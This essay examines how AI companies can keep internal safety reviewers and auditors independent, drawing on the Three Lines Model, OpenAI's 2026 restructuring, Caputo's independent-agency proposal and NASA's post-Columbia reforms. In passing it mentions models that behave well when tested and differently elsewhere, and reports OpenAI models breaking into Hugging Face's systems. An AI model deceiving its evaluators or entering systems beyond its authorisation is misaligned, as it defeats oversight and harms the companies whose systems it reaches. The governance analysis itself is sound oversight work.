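# Keeping internal safety and audit staff independent inside AI companies

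## Who reviews safety inside an AI company, and what independence means

Companies that develop the most capable AI models employ some people to make those models safe and others to check whether that work is good enough. These reviewers work either in a safety review team, which tests another team's safeguards, or in internal audit, which tests whether the company's risk controls work and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it checks. All of them draw a salary from the company they judge. Many know the engineers personally, some built parts of the systems they now review, and some will later return to engineering. Companies therefore need a way to get honest answers from reviewers who have these ties.

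Suppose a company is about to release a model that can answer detailed questions about biology. A safeguards team builds a filter, a smaller program that checks each request and blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens. A red team, a group that tests the filter by attacking it, spends two weeks trying to get past it and records how often it succeeds. Internal auditors then check whether the red team's testing was sound, without repeating the attacks. They ask who chose the prompts, whether the safeguards team had seen them beforehand, what happened to unfavorable results, and whether anyone changed the pass mark as the launch date approached. A board committee then receives a report from management on how high the risk is and another from the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, on how far the directors can trust management's account.

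The two reports exist because the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk but depends on the executives it oversees for information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that non-executive directors work part-time and that executives may tell them what they think the directors want to hear.

### The Three Lines Model

Many companies outside AI, especially banks, divide this work according to the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published a version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line makes the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line consists of specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of core operations and gives the board independent assurance about everyone else. In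 the example, the safeguards team belongs to the first line, the red team to the second and the auditors to the third. The board committee sits above all three, and outside evaluators provide a further check.

AI companies fit this scheme awkwardly because their safety teams tend to do first-line and second-line work at once. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, counts fine-tuning a model on curated data and restricting who may use it as first-line work, and he places the lowest level of responsibility for risk at research labs with the senior researchers who lead projects. Safety staff do much of this first-line work themselves. They also advise product teams, test models and object to releases, which is second-line work. A safety team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, measures how often it refuses and then recommends a launch has both operated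 a control and reviewed it. The roles overlap because building a safeguard and breaking one require much of the same knowledge.

Some developers have separated the people who test a model from the people who build it. Schuett notes that the people who build a model often run the evaluations during training, but a separate team may test it before release with prompts the developers cannot see. Anthropic set up a team with an explicit mandate to show how the company's own alignment strategies, its methods for making models behave as intended, could fail. Internal audit is broader than either arrangement because it examines how the company manages risk as a whole, including how it decides which tests to run.

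The model's popularity is better documented than its effects. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, which Schuett cites, 88% said their organisation had adopted it, including 96% of those at financial institutions. He found no high-quality study of whether adoption reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit on its own does, including a comparison of business units at 37 multinational companies in Germany, where managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. However, the sample is small, and the study measures perceptions. Managers may feel safer after an audit whether or not anything has changed.

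Critics have also found weaknesses in the second line, where most AI safety reviewers work. Schuett summarises the 2015 criticisms of Arndorfer and Minto, who wrote about bank regulation. They argued that second-line staff often sit too close to the people who seek profit, take on their appetite for risk, and lack the expertise to challenge them. Safety reviewers at AI companies are often researchers themselves, which may make expertise less of a problem than at a bank but probably makes closeness more of one.

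### Independence and objectivity

A reviewing team is independent when the people it reviews do not control it. A company secures this independence through reporting lines, budget and the power to appoint and dismiss. Objectivity is an individual reviewer's ability to judge without bias from past work, friendships, pay or career hopes.

A team's independence and a reviewer's objectivity can each exist without the other. An auditor may work in an independent team, with a chief who answers to the board, and still be a poor judge of a filter because they recently wrote half its code. A red-teamer may judge the filter well, but a manager who is also responsible for the launch date may bury the findings. A new reporting line would help the red-teamer, but the auditor needs a different assignment.

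Five threats recur, and the filter can illustrate each of them.

The most obvious threat to independence is reviewing one's own work. Suppose an engineer moves to internal audit, and a month later her new chief asks her to review a filter she designed. She would have to find flaws she had already missed. Schuett sees the same danger when developers evaluate their own models, since they may play down a worrying result without realizing it.

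Pay can similarly compromise the independence of a reviewer who never worked on the code. If a red-teamer receives a bonus when the model ships on schedule, a flaw discovered in the last week could cost him money. Even if nobody asks him to overlook it, he may decide that the result is ambiguous and that a rerun can wait until after launch.

Friendship is harder to guard against with rules. A reviewer who sat next to the filter's lead engineer for three years will tend to read an unclear log generously, and will dread reporting a finding that delays her friend's project. But audits also depend on goodwill. Drawing on research into audits of computer systems, Schuett recommends that auditors and the teams they examine build mutual trust, with quick replies and honest communication. A company that used only strangers as reviewers would lose some of that honesty.

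Reviewers can fear for their careers without any explicit threat. A reviewer on a one-year posting expects to return to the safeguards team, and while she writes her report, she and the team's lead both know that the lead will decide on her next promotion. Schuett gives a more blatant example, in which an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release the model threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

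Even an unbiased reviewer can be misled if she depends on the reviewed team for information. If the red team asks for the filter's logs, it may receive only the ones the safeguards team selected. Schuett repeats a criticism of the Three Lines Model from earlier research on banks, that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Distance can make this worse. A reviewer who works far from the engineers avoids becoming their friend or having them influence her pay, but she also misses the informal conversations that would have told her which logs to ask for.

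When such pressures act on a team for long enough, they lead to capture, in which the reviewers come to share the interests or outlook of the people they review. This can happen without anyone making a corrupt decision. A captured team may keep meeting and filing reports that contain fewer and fewer unwelcome findings.

### The case for internal audit, and its limits

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has made the fullest argument that AI developers need an internal audit function. He argues that their safety tests are unreliable in four ways, and he proposes a task for auditors to address each. A developer may never test for some dangerous capability, so auditors would examine how the company decides which evaluations to run. Laboratory results may not hold in the outside world, so auditors would try to predict later results from earlier ones. The testers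 may have built the model themselves and want to release it, so auditors would sit in on staff discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. Most tests observe only what a model does, so they would miss a model that can behave well when tested and differently elsewhere. Auditors with the technical skill would test for this deception directly.

The same logic applies to a company's published safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause development or deployment if safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. A pause would be very expensive for a developer, so the people who decide whether safeguards are adequate have a strong incentive to conclude that they are. They could follow the framework's wording while defeating its purpose. Auditors who attend the meetings, interview staff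 and read the documents have some chance of noticing this.

Schuett sees two further benefits: internal audit could keep the board better informed and give employees a safe place to report misconduct. His example for the first is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. Most of those directors then lost their own seats. Schuett does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome, and the public facts would not support such a claim. On the second benefit, employees have less to fear from internal audit because it is separate from management, and they can report a dangerous capability to it without taking the information outside the company. He concedes that auditors do not typically handle such reports.

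Schuett weighs these benefits against three limits. One is that internal audit adds friction. Executives and senior researchers may find auditors distracting and bureaucratic, and may resist them if they expect an audit to expose their own mistakes. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, and notes that Alphabet's share price fell 9%, or about $100 billion in market value, after its chatbot Bard made errors in a public demonstration. The comparison is loose, since an audit of risk management might well have missed errors in a product demonstration.

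The second limit is capture by senior management, which often finds informal ways to influence a team that formally answers only to the board. Schuett thinks every internal audit team must keep working to secure its independence, and he wants outside auditors and red teams to complement internal audit. The third limit is that internal audit depends on skilled people, and few know both AI and auditing. There is also no settled method for auditing a frontier developer. Companies would have to teach AI to auditors or auditing to AI specialists, and Schuett suggests doing both.

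Schuett concludes that the limits of internal audit do not outweigh its benefits. He bases this judgement on other industries because, as far as public information showed, no frontier developer had an internal audit function to study. In 2022 he had noted that large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet did have internal auditors, so the gap was probably in the AI laboratories and in the auditing of AI risk. Schuett also leaves open how a developer should set the function up from day to day. Those details matter because capture and dependence on individuals are both affected by who the reviewers are, how long they stay and where they expect to work next.

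### What companies have promised

The EU's AI Act contains no rules on internal audit, as Schuett noted while the accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was still being drafted. He thought the Code might add some. The final Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Under Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models) at every level of the organisation, to give those people adequate resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code separates overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management is adequate. This is close to the Three Lines Model with a board on top. Commitment 8 assigns duties to posts and bodies,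 but it sets no term for the person who provides assurance, no rotation between units, and no conditions for that person's return to a team they have reviewed.

American companies made a more specific promise about reviewers in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord has four layers of controls and audits, and its main clauses appear in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

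| Layer | What each company promised | Nearest place in the Three Lines Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | First line |
| 2 | An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company remedies any issues | Second or third line, depending on how the company builds it |
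| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Outside the company |
| 4 | An independent board committee that oversees the people running the controls, receives their reports and those of the auditors, and makes sure the company remedies any issues | The board |

Layer two matters most for internal reviewers, but its wording leaves unclear whether they fix problems themselves. Each company promises to empower a team to "ensure all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and also to ensure that issues are remedied. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* takes this to mean that the team determines whether others have fixed the problems. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), summarises the same clause as a duty "to fix any issues". A team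 that repairs a safety filter and later checks it is reviewing its own work. Layer four supports the first reading, because its committee receives reports from "internal and external auditors", and the layer-two team is the only plausible candidate for the internal ones. But the Accord describes the outside evaluator and the board committee as "independent", and not the internal team.

The clauses on the four layers do not cover how long members of the team serve, whether they rotate, what they may not review, or what protects them if they return to work with engineers whose controls they found inadequate. A company could staff layer two with engineers on three-month loan from the safeguards team and still meet the literal terms of its commitment. The Accord is also voluntary and, as The National Law Review explains, creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

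Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting with the signatories on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. They would aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, and they committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by the same day. The White House described the joint purpose of the team and the auditor as "to monitor model safety", which is a different job from checking whether the company's own monitoring works and makes the role of layer two even less clear. The timetable also affects who will do the reviewing, because a company that had not started recruiting by early December had four weeks left, and the quickest place to find people who understand its safeguards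 is the team that built them.

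## Deciding whom the reviewers report to

A company must decide who will manage its reviewers. The manager normally hires the reviewers, influences their pay, controls their budget and can reorganise the team. Moving the team further from engineering protects it from managers who are responsible for meeting the launch date, but the team loses some of its knowledge of the models.

### Three reporting lines

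A company can put its reviewers inside the research organisation, in a separate safety division under the chief executive, or in a team that reports to the board. The table gives the usual powers under each arrangement. Companies can also combine arrangements, for example by requiring the board's consent before the chief executive dismisses the head of safety.

| | Inside research | Separate division under the chief executive | Team reporting to the board |
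|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head | Head of research | Chief executive | Board or one of its committees |
| Who sets the budget | Head of research, out of the research budget | Chief executive | Board |
| Who decides the head's pay | Head of research | Chief executive | Board or one of its committees |
| Who can delay a release | Head of research can hold a model back, and the chief executive decides on launch | Head of safety, if the chief executive delegates the power | Board can order a delay on the team's advice |

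Suppose a red team breaks a model's biology filter nine days before launch. If the red team is part of the research department, its leader tells the head of research, who can move engineers onto the filter that afternoon. The head of research can also decide that the result is tolerable without telling anyone outside the department.

A separate safety division makes disagreements with the research division visible. Its head takes the finding to the chief executive, who also hears from the head of research and has to choose between them. However, the chief executive controls both their careers and, like the head of research, usually wants to launch.

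A team that reports to the board can tell the directors that the chief executive has accepted a serious risk. But part-time directors may need more than nine days to meet and understand the problem. This kind of team is better placed to check whether bad results reach the right people than to judge each result itself.

Budgets at an AI company also include computing power. To test a large model, a reviewer needs both that computing power and access to versions the company has not released. If the research department controls both, even a reviewer whose salary comes from the board must ask that department for the means to do the job.

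### OpenAI's move of safety into research

OpenAI moved its safety teams under research in July 2026. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Wired obtained the memo, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes from it. The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made a similar move less than two years earlier.

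Chen's reason, he wrote, was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that integration would give safety "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions." This is a strong argument, because a safety researcher who joins a project at the start can ask for different training data or a different design while either is still easy to change. A reviewer who first sees the finished model, with a launch date already set, can do little except approve it or object. Objecting is harder at that point, so a company that relies on late objections may hear very few of them.

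Critics answer that a safety team inside research is less independent than one that reports separately, and has less leverage to delay or block a product. This argument is equally strong. An executive who answers for both research and safety has to weigh a research goal against a safety objection before anyone else sees the conflict. Even if she always weighs them fairly, the chief executive and the board learn only her conclusion. Staff can also predict which objections will be unwelcome, and some will stop raising them.

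Chen's argument is strongest for the people who build safeguards, since they need to be involved early, while the critics' argument is strongest for the people who judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's safety organisation did both kinds of work. According to The Next Web, Heidecke's remit covered model alignment and evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

There is some evidence from the following month that the integrated arrangement can stop work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August OpenAI paused two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports Glaese as saying that staff could not proceed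 with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. This intervention came during training, where Chen had said integration would help. But OpenAI's models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the hacking ability of its forthcoming Astra model had raised fears, so senior managers had every reason to agree on a pause. The pause is therefore little evidence about the harder case, in which safety staff object and the rest of research does not.

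OpenAI's critics also point to the reported breakup of its Preparedness team, which had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

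No one disputes the division by subject. Constantin concluded from it that no single team still had the whole picture. According to OpenAI, Jain has it, but under the July memo she reports to Glaese. The person who puts the separate risk assessments together is therefore still part of the combined research and safety organisation.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI also has a body partly outside this hierarchy, the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI created it in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. The group brings together leaders from across the company to advise the chief executive and the board. An OpenAI spokesperson said in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* that a later restructuring put all safety governance under the group.

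The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group's powers. Before a release the framework covers, the group receives a report on what the model can do and, if the model needs special safeguards, another on how well those work. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose different conditions. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

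"OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership can accept a risk that the group considers too high. It can also decide without the group's participation, because the framework expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster".

Leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them to preserve knowledge and experience. The possibility of reappointment also gives a member who wants to stay a reason to keep leadership content. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and leadership expects to rotate the post. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group at the time of the restructuring, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety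 researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed addressed an open letter to the group in October, so it apparently continued after she left.

The board has the strongest formal power to stop a release. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the framework, the board can also reverse leadership's decision or require a different course. To use these powers well, directors need to know when the advisory group and leadership disagree.

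### Caputo's proposal

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) discusses the first version of the framework. Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, saw a circular arrangement in it. The board relies on the Preparedness team and the advisory group for information with which to check the chief executive, but the chief executive controls who sits in those groups. He added that yearly turnover left the advisory group little time to build institutional memory. He also noted that the group could filter which findings went upward, because if it disagreed with the Preparedness team about a risk, it could recommend that nobody act.

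His model was the independent US government agency, such as the Federal Reserve. The president can dismiss the Federal Reserve's governors only for cause, such as misconduct. Their 14-year terms are staggered so that no president can quickly replace them all, and the Federal Reserve funds itself with interest from government securities instead of an annual grant from Congress. A president who wants a short economic boom before an election therefore has little leverage over the people who set interest rates.

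Caputo proposed three similar protections for safety staff at AI companies. Members of OpenAI's Preparedness team and advisory group would be protected from removal. They would be appointed through a process such as board ratification, whereas OpenAI had promised only consultation. The company would also set aside money for both groups that did not depend on its continued growth, so members could oppose the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods.

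Caputo concedes that safety teams with secure posts could obstruct decisions, and that money spent on them cannot go towards delivering the benefits of AI. American courts have increasingly rejected independent agencies on the similar ground that they weaken the executive. Caputo thinks the objection is weaker inside an AI company, because a company's pursuit of profit can diverge from the public good, whereas an elected government at least serves the public. He still considers outside regulation necessary, and he accepts that internal institutions may fail even with these protections, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

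The 2025 framework contains none of his three remedies:

| Caputo's remedy | Rule in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Protection from removal | None for the advisory group or the staff who report to it |
| Board ratification of appointments | Leadership appoints the members and the chair, with no mention of the board |
| Ring-fenced money | Leadership is responsible for resources |

Caputo mentions a requirement to consult the board on appointments, but the framework's second version omits it, moving slightly away from his proposal. Information still flows much as he described. The advisory group sends its recommendations to leadership, and the board's committee can require reports from leadership. The framework's decision-making rules give the group no separate way to take a disagreement to the directors.

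OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for American and European law, refers readers to the same decision-making rules. It also says that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees material changes to that companion document.

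The directors may be getting better at using the information they receive. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which has appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director. The Foundation describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. An expert director can ask better questions, but he still needs to know which recommendations leadership has rejected.

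Caputo's remedies would also need additions to work inside a company. Protection from dismissal does not stop a chief executive from reorganising a team. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and gave the leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". Constantin notes that nobody appeared to lose a job when OpenAI redistributed the Preparedness work in July. The alignment teams did not exist mainly to review other people's work, but a company could reorganise its reviewers in the same way. The board would therefore have to approve merging or closing the review team, as well as dismissing its head. The team's ring-fenced budget would have to include computing power.

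The comparison with the Federal Reserve is also imperfect because a company can amend the policy that would protect its safety staff, whereas the president alone cannot rewrite the law that protects the Fed's governors. Protections that only the board can change would be safer than ones the chief executive can change, but they would still depend on the directors' willingness to defend them.

### What other developers publish

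Anthropic has gone furthest in separating control of the whole company from financial interest. Caputo describes how its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, is to gain power over time until it can determine the company's direction. Below the trust, the arrangement has been closer to OpenAI's. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether safeguards were adequate. Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so a senior research leader helped judge whether the results of research were safe to release.

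Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 names internal councils, including one on responsibility and safety and another on the safety of highly capable AI, that may review plans for dealing with a dangerous capability. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, of the same month, leaves the decision on release to a leadership team after reviewers have assessed the remaining risk. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 makes "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, which is closer to running controls than to checking them.

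These documents show what the four companies had published by those dates, and the companies revise them often. None of the versions described here has rules on rotating reviewers, seconding staff to a reviewing team and back, or protecting a head of safety review from dismissal. OpenAI's framework rotates the members and chair of its advisory group but has no such rule for the staff who run the tests and write the reports. Outsiders therefore know roughly who makes the final decision at each company, but much less about who controls the careers of those who advise the decision-makers.

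### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA has tried twice to separate its safety staff from the programmes they check, each time after losing a space shuttle and its crew. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator, who runs the agency. NASA created the office. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. It broke up because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch.

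The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the earlier reform had left an important gap. The safety office at headquarters reported to the Administrator, but it did not directly control the shuttle's safety staff, who depended on the shuttle programme for money. These staff also lacked the means to do detailed analyses of their own, so in meetings they usually faced engineers with more data and more people. The board concluded that cost and schedule pressure could easily influence safety judgements without anyone intending it.

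Engineers knew about the foam strike while Columbia was still in orbit, and some wanted photographs of the wing. Safety representatives attended the meetings that discussed the damage, but according to the investigators, they went along with the analysis and did not question it independently. Having an office at the top of the organisation did not help them, because the shuttle programme still controlled their funding and information.

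The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It alone could grant exceptions to technical requirements, and it would check for itself whether a shuttle was ready to launch. They also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

NASA set up a technical authority in 2005 and reworked it over the next two years. Senior engineers, safety officials and medical officers now hold formal authority through a reporting line that runs outside programme management to the Administrator. Programmes do not pay for these posts. The people who hold them can take disagreements with a programme manager up that line, and the manager has no say over whether their posts continue.

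In an early review in 2005, the Return to Flight Task Group, a panel that NASA appointed to check its response to the accident, gave the changes a limited endorsement. It accepted that NASA had met the recommendation on independent authority that applied before the next flight. But that recommendation required a detailed plan, which is easier to produce than a change in behaviour. Seven members of the panel separately criticised NASA's leadership and the rigour of its work.

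The new arrangement faced a stronger test in June 2006, before the second flight after the accident. NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned a part of the fuel tank that could still shed foam. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. The two officials accepted his decision, and the shuttle flew safely in July. Under the new arrangement, a clear objection had reached the person who could act on it, which had not happened in 2003, but the objectors had no veto.

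We can't tell from NASA's later safety record how much the reform helped. The shuttle made 22 more flights before it retired in 2011, and all the crews returned safely. Before that, two crews had died in 113 flights, and at that rate, 22 flights in a row would have ended safely about two times in three without any improvement. NASA also changed the fuel tank, inspected the shuttles in orbit and prepared rescue flights during the same years.

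The investigators' account of what went wrong is more useful to an AI company than the later record, because it shows that reporting directly to the top does little when the people under review still fund the reviews and supply all the analysis. An AI company would repeat NASA's 1986 reform if it had its chief safety officer report directly to the chief executive but left the testers' budget and computing power with research.

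### A choice for 300 people and for 5,000

A company of 300 people may have only five or six reviewers. Placing them under the head of research would be risky, because in a company this small that person is probably involved in every important model. If they reported only to the board, they would have no manager for most of the year. The best choice is for the review team's head to report to the chief executive on daily work, while a board committee controls that person's appointment, dismissal and pay. The committee would also approve the team's budget, including its computing power. The engineers who build safeguards can stay in research, where they have the early influence that Chen wants.

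The head of this small team should be able to hold a release for a short fixed time, perhaps five working days. The chief executive could then go ahead, but only after giving the committee written reasons. As in NASA's arrangement in 2006, the reviewers would get a hearing and someone else would take responsibility for the decision. The company would sometimes lose a week to an objection that proved wrong. If a single auditor or an outside firm checks the reviewers, its contract should be with the committee.

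A company of 5,000 is large enough to separate the three kinds of work. Safety engineers would remain in research. A safety review division under the chief executive would test their safeguards with its own staff and computing power, and its head would have the same authority to hold a release. Internal audit would report to the board and check both groups, including whether objections reached the directors in their original form. No one could dismiss the head of either reviewing team, or merge or close the team, without the board's consent. Engineers would face questions from two groups and some releases would take longer, but at this size few directors or executives can learn about a concealed test result by talking to the people who ran the test.

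## Stopping people from reviewing their own work

A review team with the right manager and its own budget can still assign a former engineer to judge something she made. Auditors and bank regulators address this with a look-back period, a time after leaving a job during which people may not review work they did in it.

### The rules for auditors and banks

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) tell auditors not to assess activities they used to be responsible for. If an auditor was responsible for an activity within the previous 12 months, the Institute presumes that she is not objective about it, without requiring proof of bias. The presumption applies to assurance, in which an auditor examines evidence and gives the board a conclusion to rely on.

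The rule is looser for advisory work, in which an auditor helps a manager who has asked for advice. An auditor may advise on her former activity at any time, as long as she first discloses the possible conflict to the person who asked. An engineer who built a biology filter and moved to internal audit in April could help her old team plan a better test of it in June, but she could not yet tell the board that the filter works. The old team knows her history and can discount her advice, whereas directors would take her conclusion as independent.

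Advice can also create a conflict. If the audit team recommends a test in June and assesses that test in December, it is reviewing its own advice. The chief audit executive must then confirm that the advice does not compromise the later assessment, and staff the assessment accordingly.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2012), which writes international guidance for bank regulators, issued guidance on internal audit after the financial crisis and restated it in January 2026 as *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026). Under the restated guidance, auditors should not design, select, implement or operate specific controls, although managers may ask for their views. Auditors who come from elsewhere in the bank should not audit their previous responsibilities until a "sufficiently long" cooling-off period has passed, but the Committee does not specify a number of months. The guidance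 has no equivalent of the Institute's disclosure rule for advice, and leaves the terms on which auditors may advise to each bank's audit charter.

The Committee also wants a written policy for staff who rotate between internal audit and other departments. An auditor who has spent a rotation in a department should wait before auditing it, and so should an outside expert who has worked as a consultant in the area under audit. When a bank uses its own specialists as "guest auditors", the head of internal audit must protect the team's objectivity just as they would with outside experts.

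National regulators can set the length of the period, which the Committee leaves open. Bahrain's banking rulebook, in *HC-6.5.22* (2018), uses nearly the same wording as the Committee but sets the period at one year. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Internal audit function and its outsourcing* encourages institutions with more than $10 billion in assets to adopt professional standards such as the Institute's.

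These rules cover internal auditors but not a red team in the second line. Red-teamers who repair the filters they test have the same conflict of interest, so an AI company would have to extend the rules to them through its own policy.

### What counts as someone's own work

One person's work at an AI company is hard to separate from another's, because teams share code, training data and the tools that score test results. Models can also share safeguards or even be the same underlying model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on two of Anthropic's models, explains that they differ only in the classifiers (automatic filters) that Anthropic added to Fable. An older model can also be part of a newer product. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, requests that trigger Fable 5's filters can fall back to the earlier Opus 4.8. An engineer who had worked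 only on Opus 4.8 would therefore have contributed to the Fable 5 product.

Suppose an engineer on a safeguards team tunes a misuse classifier in January, which scores each request for signs of danger. She sets it to block anything above 70 out of 100 because a stricter setting had blocked too many biology students. She joins internal audit in April. In September, a product team she has never worked with is about to release a newer model that uses the same classifier, and the chief audit executive asks her to review it. Whether she should accept depends on how the company defines "her own work."

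| Test | Question | Answer in September |
|---|---|---|
| Same team | Did she recently belong to the team under review? | No, so she may do the whole review |
| Same system | Did she work on the system under review? | It depends on whether the "system" is the model, the classifier or both |
| Same decision | Will the review judge a choice she made, or one that relied on her work? | Yes, so she may not review the classifier or the decision to reuse it, but she may review the rest |

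The same-team test is the easiest to apply, since personnel records show who worked where. In this case it would wrongly allow her to judge her own setting of 70. It would also stop her from reviewing her old team's emergency response plan, even if she had no part in it. Its main advantage is that it keeps her from reviewing her friends' work.

The same-system test comes closer, but the company has to decide where a system ends. If the system is the model, she is allowed to review all of it, because it did not exist in January. If the system includes everything that runs alongside the model, she is barred from checking who can copy the model's files, a subject she has never worked on. Treating each component as a system gives a sensible answer here, but the company would need an accurate list of the components in every model.

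Accountants use something close to the same-decision test. Under the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA (2025), bookkeeping for an audit client creates a self-review threat when the results may affect the accounts on which the firm will give an opinion. An older version, published with South Africa's *Auditing Profession Act, 2005*, applies the idea to people who change jobs, such as an auditor who used to work for the client and whose past decisions or work are now being evaluated in the audit. The equivalent questions in September are whether 70 is still the right setting and whether the product team was right to rely on her January results.

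Decisions are harder to trace than jobs, which weakens this test. Dozens of people may have worked on a classifier, and excluding all of them would leave few reviewers who understand it. The accountants' code distinguishes work that takes judgement from work that is routine or mechanical, such as posting entries that the client has already coded. Only work that takes judgement should exclude a reviewer, so someone who decided which model answers count as failures would be excluded, but someone who only renamed a field in a shared logging tool would not.

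California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), enacted in September 2026, regulates AI auditors from 2029. It bars an auditor from evaluating a system, process or control that the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated, however long ago. It also bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit or material participation in it. An earlier draft would have excluded anyone the company had employed in any job during those 12 months.

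The final version better suits a field where useful auditors have often worked for a developer. It covers auditors who assess AI on behalf of a third party, so it probably doesn't cover a developer's own staff. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead. A developer could still copy the combination for its internal reviewers.

### Does a 12-month rule fit fast releases?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Opus 5 on 24 July, going by the dates on each model's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were out by 22 September. These four releases came 35 days apart on average, not counting the smaller Sonnet 5. At that pace, a 12-month look-back period would cover about ten releases.

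Safeguards can outlast models, so 12 months may not be too long, even though the models an engineer worked on in January are old by September. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same potentially risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that they allow users to look for security flaws in source code, a change it had also made for Opus 5. This doesn't prove that the code is the same, but a company that wants a new filter to do what the old one did has little reason to start again.

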